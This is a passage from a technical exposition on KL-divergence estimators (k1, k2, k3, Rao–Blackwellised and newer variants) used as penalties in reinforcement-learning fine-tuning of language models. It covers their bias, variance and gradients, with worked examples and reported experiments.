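Programmers can avoid most of this overhead by never holding all the logits at once. Zhao and colleagues wrote a GPU routine that works through the vocabulary in tiles and keeps only running totals. The routine in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) handles a block of positions at a time and recomputes the logits during the backward pass instead of storing them. On that system, the exact KL took about as long to compute as the sampled-token version. Programmers can also store the network's final hidden state, which takes 8,192 bytes per position in the example above, and rebuild the logits from it when needed. All three methods give exact next-token KLs but require custom code. Schulman mentions simplicity as a reason to store only the log-probability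 of the sampled token, especially if the KL is only a diagnostic.

### Deriving k1, k2 and k3

Take a single prefix, and let u be the ratio π_ref/π for the sampled token. The three estimators are

k1 = −log u

k2 = ½(log u)²

k3 = u − 1 − log u

k1 is the log-ratio ρ that PPO programs subtract from the reward. It is unbiased, but when the two models are close it is negative for about half of the samples. The KL is then a small difference between large positive and negative contributions, and it takes many samples to measure.

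k2 comes from a Taylor expansion. The average of u under the policy is 1, because Σ π · (π_ref/π) = Σ π_ref = 1. Since u = exp(−ρ), expanding the exponential gives

1 = E[exp(−ρ)] = 1 − E[ρ] + ½E[ρ²] − (1/6)E[ρ³] + …

E[ρ] is the KL, so

KL = E[½ρ²] − (1/6)E[ρ³] + …

If every log-ratio is small, the cubic term is much smaller than the squared one. The k2 estimator keeps only the squared term, so it is biased but never negative.

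Schulman reaches the same conclusion through f-divergences, which are averages of f(u) for a convex function f. When the two distributions are close, all f-divergences with the same second derivative at u = 1 agree up to second order. That derivative is 1 for both −log u and ½(log u)². The second function is convex only up to u = e, but the approximation needs only smoothness near 1. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) gives the exact average of k2 as half the variance of the log-ratio plus half the square of the KL. So k2 is accurate when the KL is small and the variance is close to twice the KL.

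k3 removes the bias with a control variate, a quantity whose average is already known and whose fluctuations offset those of the estimate. Here the control variate is u − 1, which averages zero and falls when −log u rises. For any constant λ,

−log u + λ(u − 1)

is an unbiased estimate of the KL. The best λ depends on both distributions and is hard to compute, so Schulman chose λ = 1, which guarantees that no estimate is negative. To prove this, let g(u) = u − 1 − log u. Its derivative, 1 − 1/u, is negative for u below 1 and positive above it. So g falls until u = 1 and rises afterwards, and its minimum is g(1) = 0. Geometrically, k3 is the vertical gap between the curve log u and its tangent at u = 1.

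Whether λ = 1 also reduces the noise depends on the two distributions. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025), in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, show that the covariance of −log u and u − 1 is minus the sum of the reverse and forward KL. It follows that

Var(k3) = Var(k1) + Var(u) − 2·[ KL(π‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π) ]

The best λ is the sum in brackets divided by Var(u), and k3 has lower variance than k1 only if Var(u) is less than twice that sum.

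### Near the reference and away from it

Suppose there are two tokens, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. The table shows each estimator's average and standard deviation for three policies, with one sample per estimate. k1 and k3 are unbiased, so their averages equal the KL.

| Policy's probability of A | KL | k1 st. dev. | k2 average | k2 st. dev. | k3 st. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
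| 0.6 | 0.0201 | 0.199 | 0.0199 | 0.0041 | 0.0055 |
| 0.9 | 0.368 | 0.659 | 0.285 | 0.337 | 0.674 |
| 0.99 | 0.637 | 0.457 | 0.307 | 0.738 | 4.467 |

When the policy gives A a probability of 0.6, k1 is ln 1.2 ≈ 0.182 for A and ln 0.8 ≈ −0.223 for B, both about ten times the KL in magnitude. k3 is 0.0157 for A and 0.0269 for B, so either token alone gives a fair estimate. To bring the standard error down to a tenth of the KL, k1 needs about 9,700 samples and k3 needs eight.

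In the running example, a policy that gives A probability 0.9 matches π*'s distribution for the token after an A. For this policy, k2 is 23% too low on average, and k3 is slightly noisier than k1. When the policy draws B, u is 5 and k3 is 2.39, compared with 0.14 when it draws A. In the formula for Var(k3), Var(u) is 1.778 and twice the sum of the two KLs is 1.758, so k3's variance is only slightly larger than k1's. With this reference model, k3 becomes noisier than k1 once the policy's probability of A passes about 0.898, and at 0.99 it is nearly ten times as noisy.

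The best λ is 0.97 for the first policy and 0.49 for the second. With a real vocabulary some noise remains even at the best λ, but with only two tokens it would all be removed, because −log u and u − 1 would each take two values and so be perfectly correlated.

Schulman tested the estimators on pairs of normal distributions with equal widths. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation was 20 times the KL for k1 and 1.42 times for k2 and k3, and k2's bias was only 0.2%. With a true KL of 0.5, the ratios were 2 for k1, 1.73 for k2 and 1.7 for k3, and k2's bias was 25%. Schulman concluded that k3 "appears to be a strictly better estimator." For these distributions, however, the condition on Var(u) fails and k3 loses its advantage over k1 once the means are more than 1.12 standard deviations apart. That corresponds to a KL of 0.63, just above the larger value Schulman tested. When the means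 are two standard deviations apart, the standard deviation of k1 is 2 and that of k3 is about 7, so k3 is better than k1 only while the policy is near the reference model.

### The tail of the ratio

k1 contains only the logarithm of u, while k3 contains u itself, which can be enormous. The variance of u is

Var(u) = E[u²] − 1 = Σ π_ref²/π − 1

This is the chi-square divergence of π_ref from π. A token's term in the sum grows without limit as the policy's probability for it approaches zero, if the reference model still assigns it non-negligible probability.

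A token with probability 0.01 under the reference model and one in a million under the policy adds 100 to the chi-square divergence but almost nothing to the average of k1. The policy draws it about once in a million tokens, and k3 is then close to 10,000. In a sample without that token, the average of k3 is typically too low by about 0.01, which is half the true value if the next-token KL is 0.02. A KL curve based on k3 may therefore be too low most of the time, with occasional spikes. Reward maximisation creates such tokens because it lowers the probability of responses that are likely under the reference model but have low reward.

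The variance at a single token is finite, though it can be huge, because the softmax is over a finite vocabulary. It can be infinite for continuous variables or responses of unlimited length.

Liu and colleagues dispute Schulman's verdict on k3 with two counterexamples. In one, the policy is uniform between 0 and 1 and the reference is uniform between 0 and 2, so the KL is ln 2 ≈ 0.693. Every sample from the policy has u = 1/2, so u averages 1/2 instead of 1, and k3 always equals ln 2 − 1/2 ≈ 0.193, which is too low. The proof that k3 is unbiased assumes that the policy can produce everything the reference can, but here half of the reference's probability is on values the policy never produces. A softmax satisfies the assumption because it gives every token some probability, but a sampler that discards unlikely tokens can violate it.

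The other counterexample shows the effect of infinite variance. The reference is a standard normal distribution, and the policy is a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.2. For normal distributions, k3 has finite variance only if the policy's variance is more than half the reference's, and here the policy's variance is 0.04 and the reference's is 1. Liu and colleagues ran the experiment four times with 10,000 samples each. The true KL was 1.134, and the averages of k1 lay between 1.126 and 1.135. Those of k3 were 0.66, 0.68, 0.81 and 0.98. In theory k3 is unbiased here, and Liu and colleagues attribute the gap to sampling error. The observed standard deviation of k3 was a poor guide to this error. It was smallest, about 1.5, in the run with the lowest average, and it was 26.7 in another run.

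### Summing over tokens or using the whole response

For a response of T tokens, a program can apply k1, k2 or k3 to each token's ratio u_t and add the results, or apply it once to the ratio for the whole response, U = u_1 · u_2 · … · u_T. The two methods give the same value with k1 but different values with k2 and k3.

Shah and colleagues describe summing over tokens as the common practice and note that the sums of k1 and of k3 are both unbiased when the policy generated the responses. At any prefix, u_t − 1 averages zero, so the average of k3 is the next-token KL. By the chain rule, the expected sum of these next-token KLs is the KL over responses. Applying k3 to U is also unbiased, since U averages 1. Both versions of k2 are biased, the whole-response version much more so. Its average is at least half the square of the total KL, or 200 when the KL is 20 nats.

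For an example, take a response of 100 independent tokens, each with the probabilities 0.6 and 0.5 from above. The total KL is 2.01.

| Estimator | Sum over tokens: average | St. dev. | Whole response: average | St. dev. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | 2.01 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 1.99 |
| k2 | 1.99 | 0.04 | 4.00 | 4.80 |
| k3 | 2.01 | 0.05 | 2.01 | 7.36 |

k3 is about 36 times less noisy than k1 when summed over tokens, but almost four times as noisy as k1 when applied to the whole response. Each token's probability is close to its reference value, but the small differences multiply: Var(u) is only 0.042 for one token, while Var(U) is 1.042¹⁰⁰ − 1 ≈ 58 for the whole response (computed with the unrounded factor). In very short responses, k3 can instead be noisier when summed over tokens. For π* in the running example, its standard deviation is 0.64 when summed over the two tokens and 0.20 when applied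 to the whole response.

Dividing the sum by a fixed number only changes its scale, but dividing each response's sum by its own length T changes what it measures, because T depends on tokens after position t. As a result, (u_t − 1)/T may not average to zero, so k1 and k3 can have different averages. Unbiasedness also requires that the tokens be sampled from the distribution the estimator assumes. PyTorch's *torchrl.objectives.llm.k3 kl token estimate*, a documentation page for a reinforcement learning library, states that on tokens from any other source the k3 result no longer estimates either KL. A later section covers this problem.

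### Exact next-token KLs along sampled responses

Amini and colleagues propose a compromise between sampling and exact computation. The policy samples a response as usual, and at every prefix the program computes the exact next-token KL instead of using the sampled token's log-ratio:

K_RB(y) = Σ_t KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_ref(· | s_t) )

This estimator is unbiased by the chain rule, and none of its terms are negative. The formula contains no ratio outside a logarithm, so large values of u do not enter it directly. The estimator is still random because the prefixes are sampled.

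The method adds little computing time. The final layer of a network with hidden size d already performs on the order of d · V operations to produce the logits at one position, and the KL adds on the order of V. Memory is the larger concern, for the reasons given earlier. Amini and colleagues reported in 2025 that the open-source RLHF libraries did not offer this estimator.

They call it Rao–Blackwellised, after a theorem in statistics: replacing an estimate with its conditional average, given some of the information behind it, never increases its variance. For one token the proof takes one line. The variance of the log-ratio splits into two parts,

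Var(ρ_t) = Var( E[ρ_t | s_t] ) + E[ Var(ρ_t | s_t) ]

E[ρ_t | s_t] is the exact next-token KL, so the variance of the exact version includes only the first part. The second part cannot be negative, so the exact version's variance is never larger than the sampled version's.

In the running example with the policy at π*, the log-ratio of a whole response is ln 3 for AA and −ln 3 for the others, with an average of 0.549 and a standard deviation of 0.951. The Rao–Blackwellised estimate is 0.611 if the first token is A and 0.243 if it is B. Its average is also 0.549, but its standard deviation is only 0.137, so the estimate from one response is as precise as the average of k1 over 48 responses.

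#### Where the variance guarantee fails

The sum over a response can have a larger variance than k1, although Amini and colleagues state as a theorem that it never does. *Estimating Great Expectations Under Autoregressive Language Models with Potentials* (Re, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample with two-token responses. The policy writes ax or bx, each with probability 1/2. The reference model writes ax and bx with probability 1/4 each, and bz with probability 1/2.

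Both of the policy's responses are twice as probable under the policy as under the reference, so the log-ratio of the full response is always ln 2 and k1 has zero variance. The sum of the exact next-token KLs, however, depends on which response is sampled. At the first token the KL is ½ ln(4/3) ≈ 0.144. After an a, both models give x a probability of 1, so the KL is zero. After a b, the policy gives x a probability of 1 and the reference gives it 1/3, so the KL is ln 3 ≈ 1.099. The sum is therefore 0.144 or 1.242 with equal probability. Its mean is ln 2, the true KL, but its standard deviation is 0.549.

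The argument for one token does not carry over because each term in the sum conditions on a different prefix. Let D be the difference between k1 and the Rao–Blackwellised estimate, which is the noise from the individual token draws. Then

Var(k1) = Var(K_RB) + Var(D) + 2·Cov(K_RB, D)

Removing D reduces the variance unless the covariance is strongly negative. The covariance is strongly negative when tokens with high log-ratios lead to prefixes with little further KL. In the counterexample, the log-ratio of a is ln 3 higher than that of b, but b incurs exactly ln 3 at the next token, so the two effects cancel in k1. The published proof loses these covariances because it gives each position its own independent copy of the response and later treats the copies as a single response. *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling* (2019) had described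 the same difficulty for a related family of estimators, where the law of total variance no longer guarantees a reduction once the conditioning changes from step to step.

Re and colleagues restore a guarantee by mixing the two estimates:

k1 − α·(k1 − K_RB)

The mixture is unbiased for any fixed α, and at the best α its variance is no larger than k1's. In the counterexample the best α is zero. In practice α has to be estimated from data, and the samples used to fit it should be separate from those used to estimate the KL, since reusing them can introduce bias.

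#### Measurements on trained models

To test their estimator, Amini and colleagues used a GPT-2 model trained on film reviews as the reference model. They fine-tuned it to write positive reviews with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse responses. They then sampled 4,000 continuations for each of 512 prompts, each prompt being the first two to eight tokens of a review.

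With one sample per prompt, k1 and the Rao–Blackwellised estimator both gave a KL of 6.76 averaged over the prompts, with standard deviations of 0.16 and 0.11 respectively. k3 gave 6.28, with a standard deviation of 2.54. Its worst cases came from prompts that led toward neutral or negative reviews. The fine-tuned policy rarely wrote a negative continuation, but the reference model gave such continuations high probability, so the ratio was huge when one appeared. Amini and colleagues attribute k3's low average to numerical instability, though a heavy tail that the samples mostly miss would also lower it. They applied k3 to the whole response, so this result is little evidence about the sum over tokens that most libraries use.

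Re and colleagues repeated the experiment with a policy they had trained. The standard deviations for a single response were 3.32 for k1, 2.05 for the Rao–Blackwellised estimator and 35.67 for k3. The reduction from 3.32 to 2.05 improves precision as much as sampling about 2.6 times as many responses. Fitting the coefficient λ lowered k3's standard deviation to 11.44, still well above k1's. The mixture with the best α had a standard deviation of 1.90.

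They also tested larger models, with responses of up to 256 tokens. The variance of the Rao–Blackwellised estimator, as a fraction of k1's, was:

| Policy and reference | Fraction of k1's variance |
|---|---|
| GPT-2 before and after sentiment training | 0.86 |
| Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters) before and after DPO | 0.77 |
| Gemma 2 (9 billion parameters) before and after three rounds of preference training | 0.32 |
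| Gemma 2 in consecutive rounds of that training | 0.06–0.11 |

The reduction in variance was largest when the two models were close, as it is for k3. Failures like the counterexample also occurred in practice, but they were uncommon and mild. k1 had lower variance than the Rao–Blackwellised estimator on 1.5% of all prompts, and on 12.3% of those for Tülu 3. Where k1 did better, the Rao–Blackwellised estimator's median variance was 1.13 times that of k1, and fitting α reduced this to 0.97 times.

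#### Effects on training

Amini and colleagues also derived a matching Rao–Blackwellised estimator for the gradient of the KL. It averages over all possible next tokens at each sampled prefix and accounts for how the policy affects which prefixes occur. They compared it with the k1 gradient in reinforcement learning on the same film-review task, with five runs for each. Rewards and KL values varied widely between the k1 runs, while all five Rao–Blackwellised runs had high rewards and a moderate KL.

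They then trained 18 models with each estimator, at values of β between 0.01 and 0.1, and identified the Pareto frontier, the set of models that no other model beat on both reward and KL. The Rao–Blackwellised estimator produced 76% of the models on the frontier, and 95% of those with a KL below 5. If the estimators were equally good, each would be expected to produce about half. A permutation test found both differences statistically significant. The evidence comes from one small model and one task.

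Re and colleagues measured the variance of the KL gradient at 20 checkpoints as they trained a GPT-2 sentiment policy with DPO. The Rao–Blackwellised gradient had 35% of the sampled gradient's variance at step 50 and 92% at step 938, the end of training. Most of the variance reduction therefore came early, while the policy was still close to the reference model.

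## What gradient each estimator produces

An optimiser uses only the gradient of the KL penalty, which depends on the estimator and on whether it appears in the reward or the loss. In the reward, the estimate is a constant that multiplies the score function, while in the loss, the training library differentiates the estimator's formula. PPO implementations usually put k1 in the reward, and GRPO puts k3 in the loss. According to Liu and colleagues, GRPO's designers justified this choice by citing Schulman's description of k3 as unbiased. That is true of k3's value but not of its gradient.

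The problem arises even when a policy samples a single choice y from one distribution, whether y is one token at a fixed prefix or a whole response treated as one action. Sequences add another difficulty because each token also affects later KL terms.

### The two parts of the gradient

Let f(y) be an estimate whose formula contains the policy, as k1, k2 and k3 all do. Its average is Σ_y π(y)·f(y). The parameters θ affect this sum twice, through the probabilities π(y) and through the values f(y), so the product rule gives two terms:

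∇E_{y∼π}[ f(y) ] = E_{y∼π}[ f(y) · ∇log π(y) ] + E_{y∼π}[ ∇f(y) ]

The first term accounts for changes in how often the policy draws each y, and the second for changes in the value each y receives. Tang and Munos call them the score-function derivative and the path-wise derivative.

KL in the reward produces only the first term, because the stop-gradient operator removes the second. KL in the loss produces only the second term, because the library treats the samples as fixed when it differentiates the loss, so the gradient omits θ's effect on which samples were drawn.

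If f is an unbiased estimate of the KL for every θ, the two terms add up to the true gradient of the KL. Neither term has to equal that gradient alone, so using only one of them can give a biased gradient even though f is unbiased.

For k1, ∇f is the score, which has mean zero, so the first term is the whole gradient:

∇KL(π‖π_ref) = E_{y∼π}[ −log u · ∇log π(y) ]

A correct method must match this expression on average.

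### The estimators in the reward and in the loss

Take the two-token distribution from the running example, where the reference model gives A and B a probability of 0.5 each and the policy gives A 0.9. Let θ be the logit of A, with B's logit fixed at 0. The score is then 0.1 for A and −0.9 for B, and the true gradient is

0.9 · (0.588)(0.1) + 0.1 · (−1.609)(−0.9) ≈ 0.198

The optimiser subtracts β times this gradient, so a positive value lowers the logit of A and moves the policy back toward the reference. The table compares the true gradient with each method's average gradient, for this policy and for one closer to the reference.

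| Method | Multiplier of ∇log π | Expected gradient | Policy gives A 0.6 | Policy gives A 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | −log u | ∇KL(π‖π_ref), correct | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| k1 in the loss | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k2 in the loss | −log u | ∇KL(π‖π_ref), correct | 0.097 | 0.198 |
| k3 in the loss | 1 − u | ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | 0.100 | 0.400 |
| k3 in the reward | u − 1 − log u | ∇KL(π‖π_ref) − ∇KL(π_ref‖π) | −0.003 | −0.202 |

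**k1 in the loss.** Differentiating k1 leaves ∇log π(y), because π_ref is a constant. This gradient does not depend on the reference model, so the penalty cannot pull the policy toward it. In the example, the gradient is 0.1 when A is sampled (probability 0.9) and −0.9 when B is sampled (probability 0.1), so its mean is zero. Its standard deviation for one sample is 0.3, more than the true KL gradient of 0.198. Putting k1 in the loss with weight β has the same effect as subtracting β from every reward. Unlike a well-chosen baseline, this constant does not depend on the rewards, and it usually adds noise.

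**k2 in the loss.** By the chain rule, the derivative of ½(log u)² is −log u · ∇log π. This is the correct gradient, and it matches the gradient from k1 in the reward on every sample. Tang and Munos derived the gradient of k2 earlier in 2025, and Liu and colleagues then stated its equivalence to k1 in the reward as a theorem. Their paper notes that Jaques and colleagues suggested in 2019, without proof, that the KL term might work equally well in the reward or the loss. The equivalence holds only for samples from the current policy, and only if the reward is not later clipped or rescaled, which would change a penalty in the reward but not one in the loss.

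k2 is the only estimator with a biased value, but it has the right gradient in the loss because the loss omits the sampling term. If a program included that term, the optimiser would minimise the average of k2, which is not the KL.

**k3 in the loss.** The derivative of u is −u · ∇log π, so the derivative of k3 is (1 − u) · ∇log π. The 1 averages out. In the remaining term, u converts an average under the policy into an average under the reference:

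E_{y∼π}[ −u · ∇log π(y) ] = −E_{y∼π_ref}[ ∇log π(y) ] = ∇KL(π_ref‖π)

The optimiser therefore follows the gradient of the forward KL. When the policy is close to the reference, the forward and reverse KL gradients are nearly equal, at 0.100 and 0.097, but when the policy gives A a probability of 0.9, the forward gradient is about twice as large.

Tang and Munos call this regularisation incidental because it comes entirely from the control variate u − 1, which was added only to reduce variance. The estimator −log u + λ(u − 1) is unbiased for every λ, but when it is used in the loss, its expected gradient is λ times that of the forward KL, so there is no penalty at λ = 0. The strength of the penalty therefore depends on a constant that is supposed to affect only the variance.

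When k3 is in the reward, the program computes only the sampling term of the gradient. This term is the reverse-KL gradient minus the forward-KL gradient, as Shah and colleagues also derive. In the example it is 0.198 − 0.400 = −0.202, so the penalty pushes the policy away from the reference.

The per-token penalties explain the sign. The policy draws B less often than the reference model does. With k1 in the reward, B gets a bonus of 1.61 when the policy draws it, which makes B more likely. k3 is never negative, so it cannot provide a bonus. Its penalty is 2.39 for B and only 0.14 for A, which makes B even less likely and increases the next penalty for B. k2 in the reward has the same flaw, with an expected gradient of −0.101.

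For a single choice, k3 in the reward amounts to maximising

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β·KL(π‖π_ref) + β·KL(π_ref‖π)

This objective has no maximum. The last term grows without limit as the probability of any response approaches zero, while the reverse KL stays finite if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability.

### How strongly each multiplier pulls

Both −log u and 1 − u are zero when the policy and the reference agree, and near u = 1 they have the same slope. Expanding the logarithm gives

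−log u = (1 − u) + ½(u − 1)² − (1/3)(u − 1)³ + …

so 1 − u is a first-order approximation to the correct multiplier. It is never larger, because log u ≤ u − 1. Far from u = 1 the two behave very differently.

If a token is 100 times as probable under the policy as under the reference, u is 0.01. The correct multiplier is 4.6, and it keeps growing as u shrinks. k3's multiplier is 0.99 and can never exceed 1. Liu and colleagues expect this cap to weaken the constraint late in training, when the policy has raised the probability of some responses far above the reference.

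If a token is 100 times less probable under the policy than under the reference, the correct multiplier is −4.6, but k3's is 1 − u = −99, where u is the reference probability divided by the policy probability. The policy seldom draws such a token, so the pull back toward the reference comes in rare, very large steps. The variance of 1 − u is the chi-square divergence, and when it is large, k3's values are noisy too.

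Liu and colleagues also describe a penalty with a bounded multiplier, π − π_ref, used in training the MiniMax-01 model. The multiplier comes from the squared difference between the two distributions and lies between −1 and 1. This bound prevents extreme steps but also limits how much reward the penalty can offset. In the running example, with each response treated as one choice and β = 1, the optimal policy under the squared-difference penalty writes AA every time.

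### The optimum under forward KL

With k3 in the loss and a single choice, training maximises

E_{y∼π}[ r(y) ] − β·KL(π_ref‖π)

To find the optimum, add a Lagrange multiplier λ (unrelated to the control-variate constant) for the condition that probabilities sum to one, and set the derivative with respect to π(y) to zero:

r(y) + β·π_ref(y)/π(y) − λ = 0

π(y) = β·π_ref(y) / (λ − r(y))

λ must exceed the highest reward, or some probabilities would be negative. The sum of the probabilities falls as λ rises, so only one value makes it equal to one. Tang and Munos refer to a 2020 paper by Grill and colleagues, which finds this value by binary search. It is never more than β above the highest reward.

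In the running example with β = 1, λ is about 2.551. AA has probability 0.25/(2.551 − 2.197) ≈ 0.706, and each other response has 0.25/2.551 ≈ 0.098. The table compares this optimum with π* at four values of β:

| β | AA under π* | Each other response | AA under forward-KL optimum | Each other response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.524 | 0.159 |
| 1 | 0.750 | 0.083 | 0.706 | 0.098 |
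| 1/2 | 0.964 | 0.012 | 0.840 | 0.053 |
| 1/10 | 1 − 9 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.966 | 0.011 |

At β = 1, the forward-KL optimum scores 1.094 on the original objective J, only 0.005 below the best possible value. With a weak penalty, it leaves far more probability on low-reward responses than π* does. π* multiplies each reference probability by exp(r/β), so a response's probability falls exponentially as its reward decreases. The forward-KL optimum instead divides each reference probability by λ − r, so the probability falls only in inverse proportion to λ − r.

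Forward KL restrains responses that are rare under the reference model much less than reverse KL does. Suppose one response has a reward of 1 and a reference probability of one in a million, all others have a reward of 0, and β = 0.1. The rewarded response then has a probability of about 0.02 under π*, the reverse-KL optimum, and about 0.90 under the forward-KL optimum. Forward KL averages over the reference model's responses, which almost never include this one, so the penalty comes only from lowering the probability of the others. If the rewarded response exploits a flaw in the reward model, the forward-KL optimum still produces it most of the time at this β, while the reverse-KL optimum rarely does.

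### Tests on a 100-armed bandit

Tang and Munos checked these results on a bandit problem, in which a policy repeatedly chooses one option, or arm, from a fixed set. With 100 arms, they could compute every KL and gradient exactly. They drew the reference model's logits from a standard normal distribution. For tests that began away from the reference, they added a second set of normal draws to get the policy's logits. They repeated each experiment 100 times, usually with four samples per gradient.

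The first test measured how far the gradient estimates were from the exact gradient. For the correct estimator, the error kept falling as the number of samples increased. For k1 and k3 in the loss, the error levelled off, because more samples reduce noise but not bias. Subtracting the average log-ratio of the other samples as a baseline made the correct estimator slightly less noisy.

Tang and Munos then trained the policy to minimise the KL with no reward. The correct estimator reduced the KL as expected. Using k3 in the loss also reduced it, but more slowly. k3 can do this because the forward and reverse KL both have their minimum at π = π_ref. With k1 in the loss, the KL rose over time, which they attribute to random drift.

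In the third experiment, Tang and Munos added normally distributed rewards and started the policy at the reference. With the correct estimator, the policy approached π* and came closer when each gradient used more samples. With k1 or k3 in the loss, it came no closer to π* than it was at the start. For k3, they also measured the distance to the forward-KL optimum. As they increased the number of samples, this distance continued to shrink while the distance to π* levelled off, because the policy was converging to the optimum of a different objective.

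### Tests on language models

The difference is harder to see when a language model stays near its reference. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems with β = 0.001. Using k3 in the loss gave similar rewards to the correct estimator at the same KL. They suggest that both runs stayed in a region where the forward and reverse KL are nearly equal. Using k1 in the loss resulted in the most KL for a given reward, whatever the value of β.

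They also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one, with no reward, starting far from the reference. The reverse KL fell steadily when they used the correct gradient for each token's own KL, but it barely fell with k3 in the loss.

#### k2 against k3 in the loss

Liu and colleagues compared the losses by training two Qwen2.5-Math models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, for about 200 steps. All samples came from the current policy, and β was 0.5. With k1 in the loss, the smaller model's training curves were almost indistinguishable from those of a run without a KL term. Late in training, the larger model with k1 suddenly moved further from its reference than it did without a KL term, though its rewards stayed similar.

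k2 in the loss kept both models closer to the reference than k3 did, and their rewards varied less. Their final scores, however, were slightly lower on average. For the larger model, the average over the mathematics benchmarks was 29.6% with k2, 31.4% with k3 and 41.4% without a penalty. On general reasoning benchmarks the figures were 24.5%, 25.5% and 54.1%. The penalty was evidently too strong for these tasks, which would favour whichever loss enforced it less. A comparison at a single β cannot separate the direction of the KL from its effective strength.

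#### k1 in the reward against k3 in the loss

Shah and colleagues published the broadest comparison in December 2025. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a dataset of competition mathematics. They tested each of k1 and k3 in the reward and in the loss, with β at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. For each problem, they sampled five responses of up to 1,024 tokens from the policy, and the baseline for each response was the average reward of the other four.

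| Method | Result in training |
|---|---|
| k1 in the reward | Stable |
| k1 in the loss | Unstable at several values of β |
| k3 in the reward | Partial or complete collapse at every β, for both models |
| k3 in the loss | Stable |

With k1 in the loss, Llama was unstable at every β except 0.1. Qwen was stable at 0.05 and unstable at 1, but the paper's text and a figure caption give conflicting results for 0.1. Stable Qwen runs performed about as well as runs without a KL term, as expected because the k1 term's gradient averages zero. Shah and colleagues attribute the instability to the added noise.

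One suggested explanation for the collapses with k3 in the reward is that bias and high variance together caused them. The sign error in the two-token example offers a more specific explanation, since a penalty that makes rare tokens rarer grows as training continues. In a small model of binary sequences with a known gradient, k3 in the reward also had the largest bias of the four methods.

For the two stable methods, they then tested the trained models on two other sets of mathematics problems and on college-level physics, chemistry and biology questions. k1 in the reward did better than k3 in the loss on all of them. The average relative gains at β = 0.05 were:

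| Model | Mathematics (in-domain) | Science (out-of-domain) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.21% | 19.06% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 15.94% | 3.65% |

These are percentages of the k3 score, not percentage points. The gain on the science questions was the larger one for Qwen but the smaller one for Llama, so the results do not support a general claim that the correct gradient helps mainly on unfamiliar tasks. Raising β lowered performance with both methods.

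The comparison also changes two things at once. k1 in the reward uses reverse KL and penalizes each token for the KL at later tokens, while k3 in the loss uses forward KL and penalizes each token only for its own. k2 in the loss would have helped separate these effects, because it uses reverse KL without penalizing a token for later ones, but Shah and colleagues left it out. Liu and colleagues compared k2 and k3 in the loss, which changes only the KL's direction, and found that reverse KL gave no advantage in benchmark scores. The gain in Shah and colleagues' experiments may therefore come from the treatment of later tokens, although the two sets of experiments used different models and values of β.

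Shah and colleagues tried to explain the difference in performance by measuring the forward KL and policy entropy of the trained Qwen models. The forward KL stayed lower with k3 in the loss, as expected from its gradient, and the entropy was lower with k1 in the reward. They concluded that neither measurement explained the difference.

They also trained a newer model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, to predict the inputs or outputs of short programs, with β = 0.1. The run without any KL term did best. k1 in the loss and k3 in the reward again tended to reduce performance.

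### Restoring the missing part

Using k3 in both the reward and the loss supplies both parts of its gradient, so the errors cancel. In the two-token example, the parts add up to −0.202 + 0.400 = 0.198. Shah and colleagues tried this with Qwen2.5-7B at β = 0.1 for 150 steps. k1 in the reward gave the best results on mathematics, and k3 in both places gave the best results on the science questions. Both beat k3 in the loss alone.

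Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, obtain both parts from a single expression in the loss. They define

q = π(y) / sg(π(y))

This ratio always equals 1, so multiplying by it changes no value. Its gradient, however, is ∇log π(y), which is what the sampling term requires. Their first estimator, k3++, is q·k3. By the product rule, its gradient is

k3 · ∇log π + ∇k3 = (u − 1 − log u) · ∇log π + (1 − u) · ∇log π = −log u · ∇log π

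The terms in u cancel on every sample, which leaves the correct gradient. The second estimator, k4, is q·sg(−log u). Its value equals that of k1, and its gradient is again −log u · ∇log π. The stop-gradient operator, sg, removes the ∇log π term that would come from differentiating k1 and add noise.

With samples from the current policy, using k2, k3++ or k4 in the loss therefore gives exactly the same gradient as using k1 in the reward, so none of them makes training less noisy than the others. They differ in the KL value available for logging. The k2 value is biased, the k4 value is unbiased but noisy, and the k3++ value is unbiased and less noisy than k4 when the policy is near the reference.

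For programmers who want forward KL, Zhang and Ba propose k5:

k5 = sg(u) · log u + log q

The average value of k5 is the forward KL, and its gradient is (1 − u) · ∇log π, the same as that of k3 in the loss. Using either in the loss therefore minimises the forward KL, but a program that uses k3 reports the reverse KL.

#### Exact terms for the most likely tokens

All these estimators use one sampled token at each prefix. Zhang and Ba's top-k estimator is a compromise between this and the memory-hungry exact sum over the vocabulary. For reverse KL, it works as follows:

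1. Take the k tokens to which the policy gives the highest probabilities and add up their exact terms, π_j · log(π_j/π_ref,j).
2. Draw one extra token from the rest of the vocabulary, in proportion to the policy's probabilities.
3. Compute k4 for that token, multiply it by the total probability of the tokens outside the top k, and add the result.

The value of k4 is unbiased, but its gradient is not yet correct. Differentiating π_j · log(π_j/π_ref,j) gives ∇π_j · (log(π_j/π_ref,j) + 1). The extra ∇π_j terms sum to zero over the whole vocabulary, because the probabilities always sum to one, but they don't sum to zero over the top k alone, and k4 has no matching terms for the other tokens to cancel the remainder. The uncorrected estimator therefore also minimises the total probability of the top k tokens, which moves probability to less likely ones.

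To correct this, Zhang and Ba subtract

Δ = Σ_j [ π_j − sg(π_j) ]

where the sum runs over the top k. Δ is always zero, but its gradient is exactly the unwanted term. In the two-token example with k = 1, the exact term for A contributes 0.143 to the gradient and the term for B contributes 0.145. Their sum is 0.288. The gradient of Δ is 0.090, and subtracting it gives the correct 0.198.

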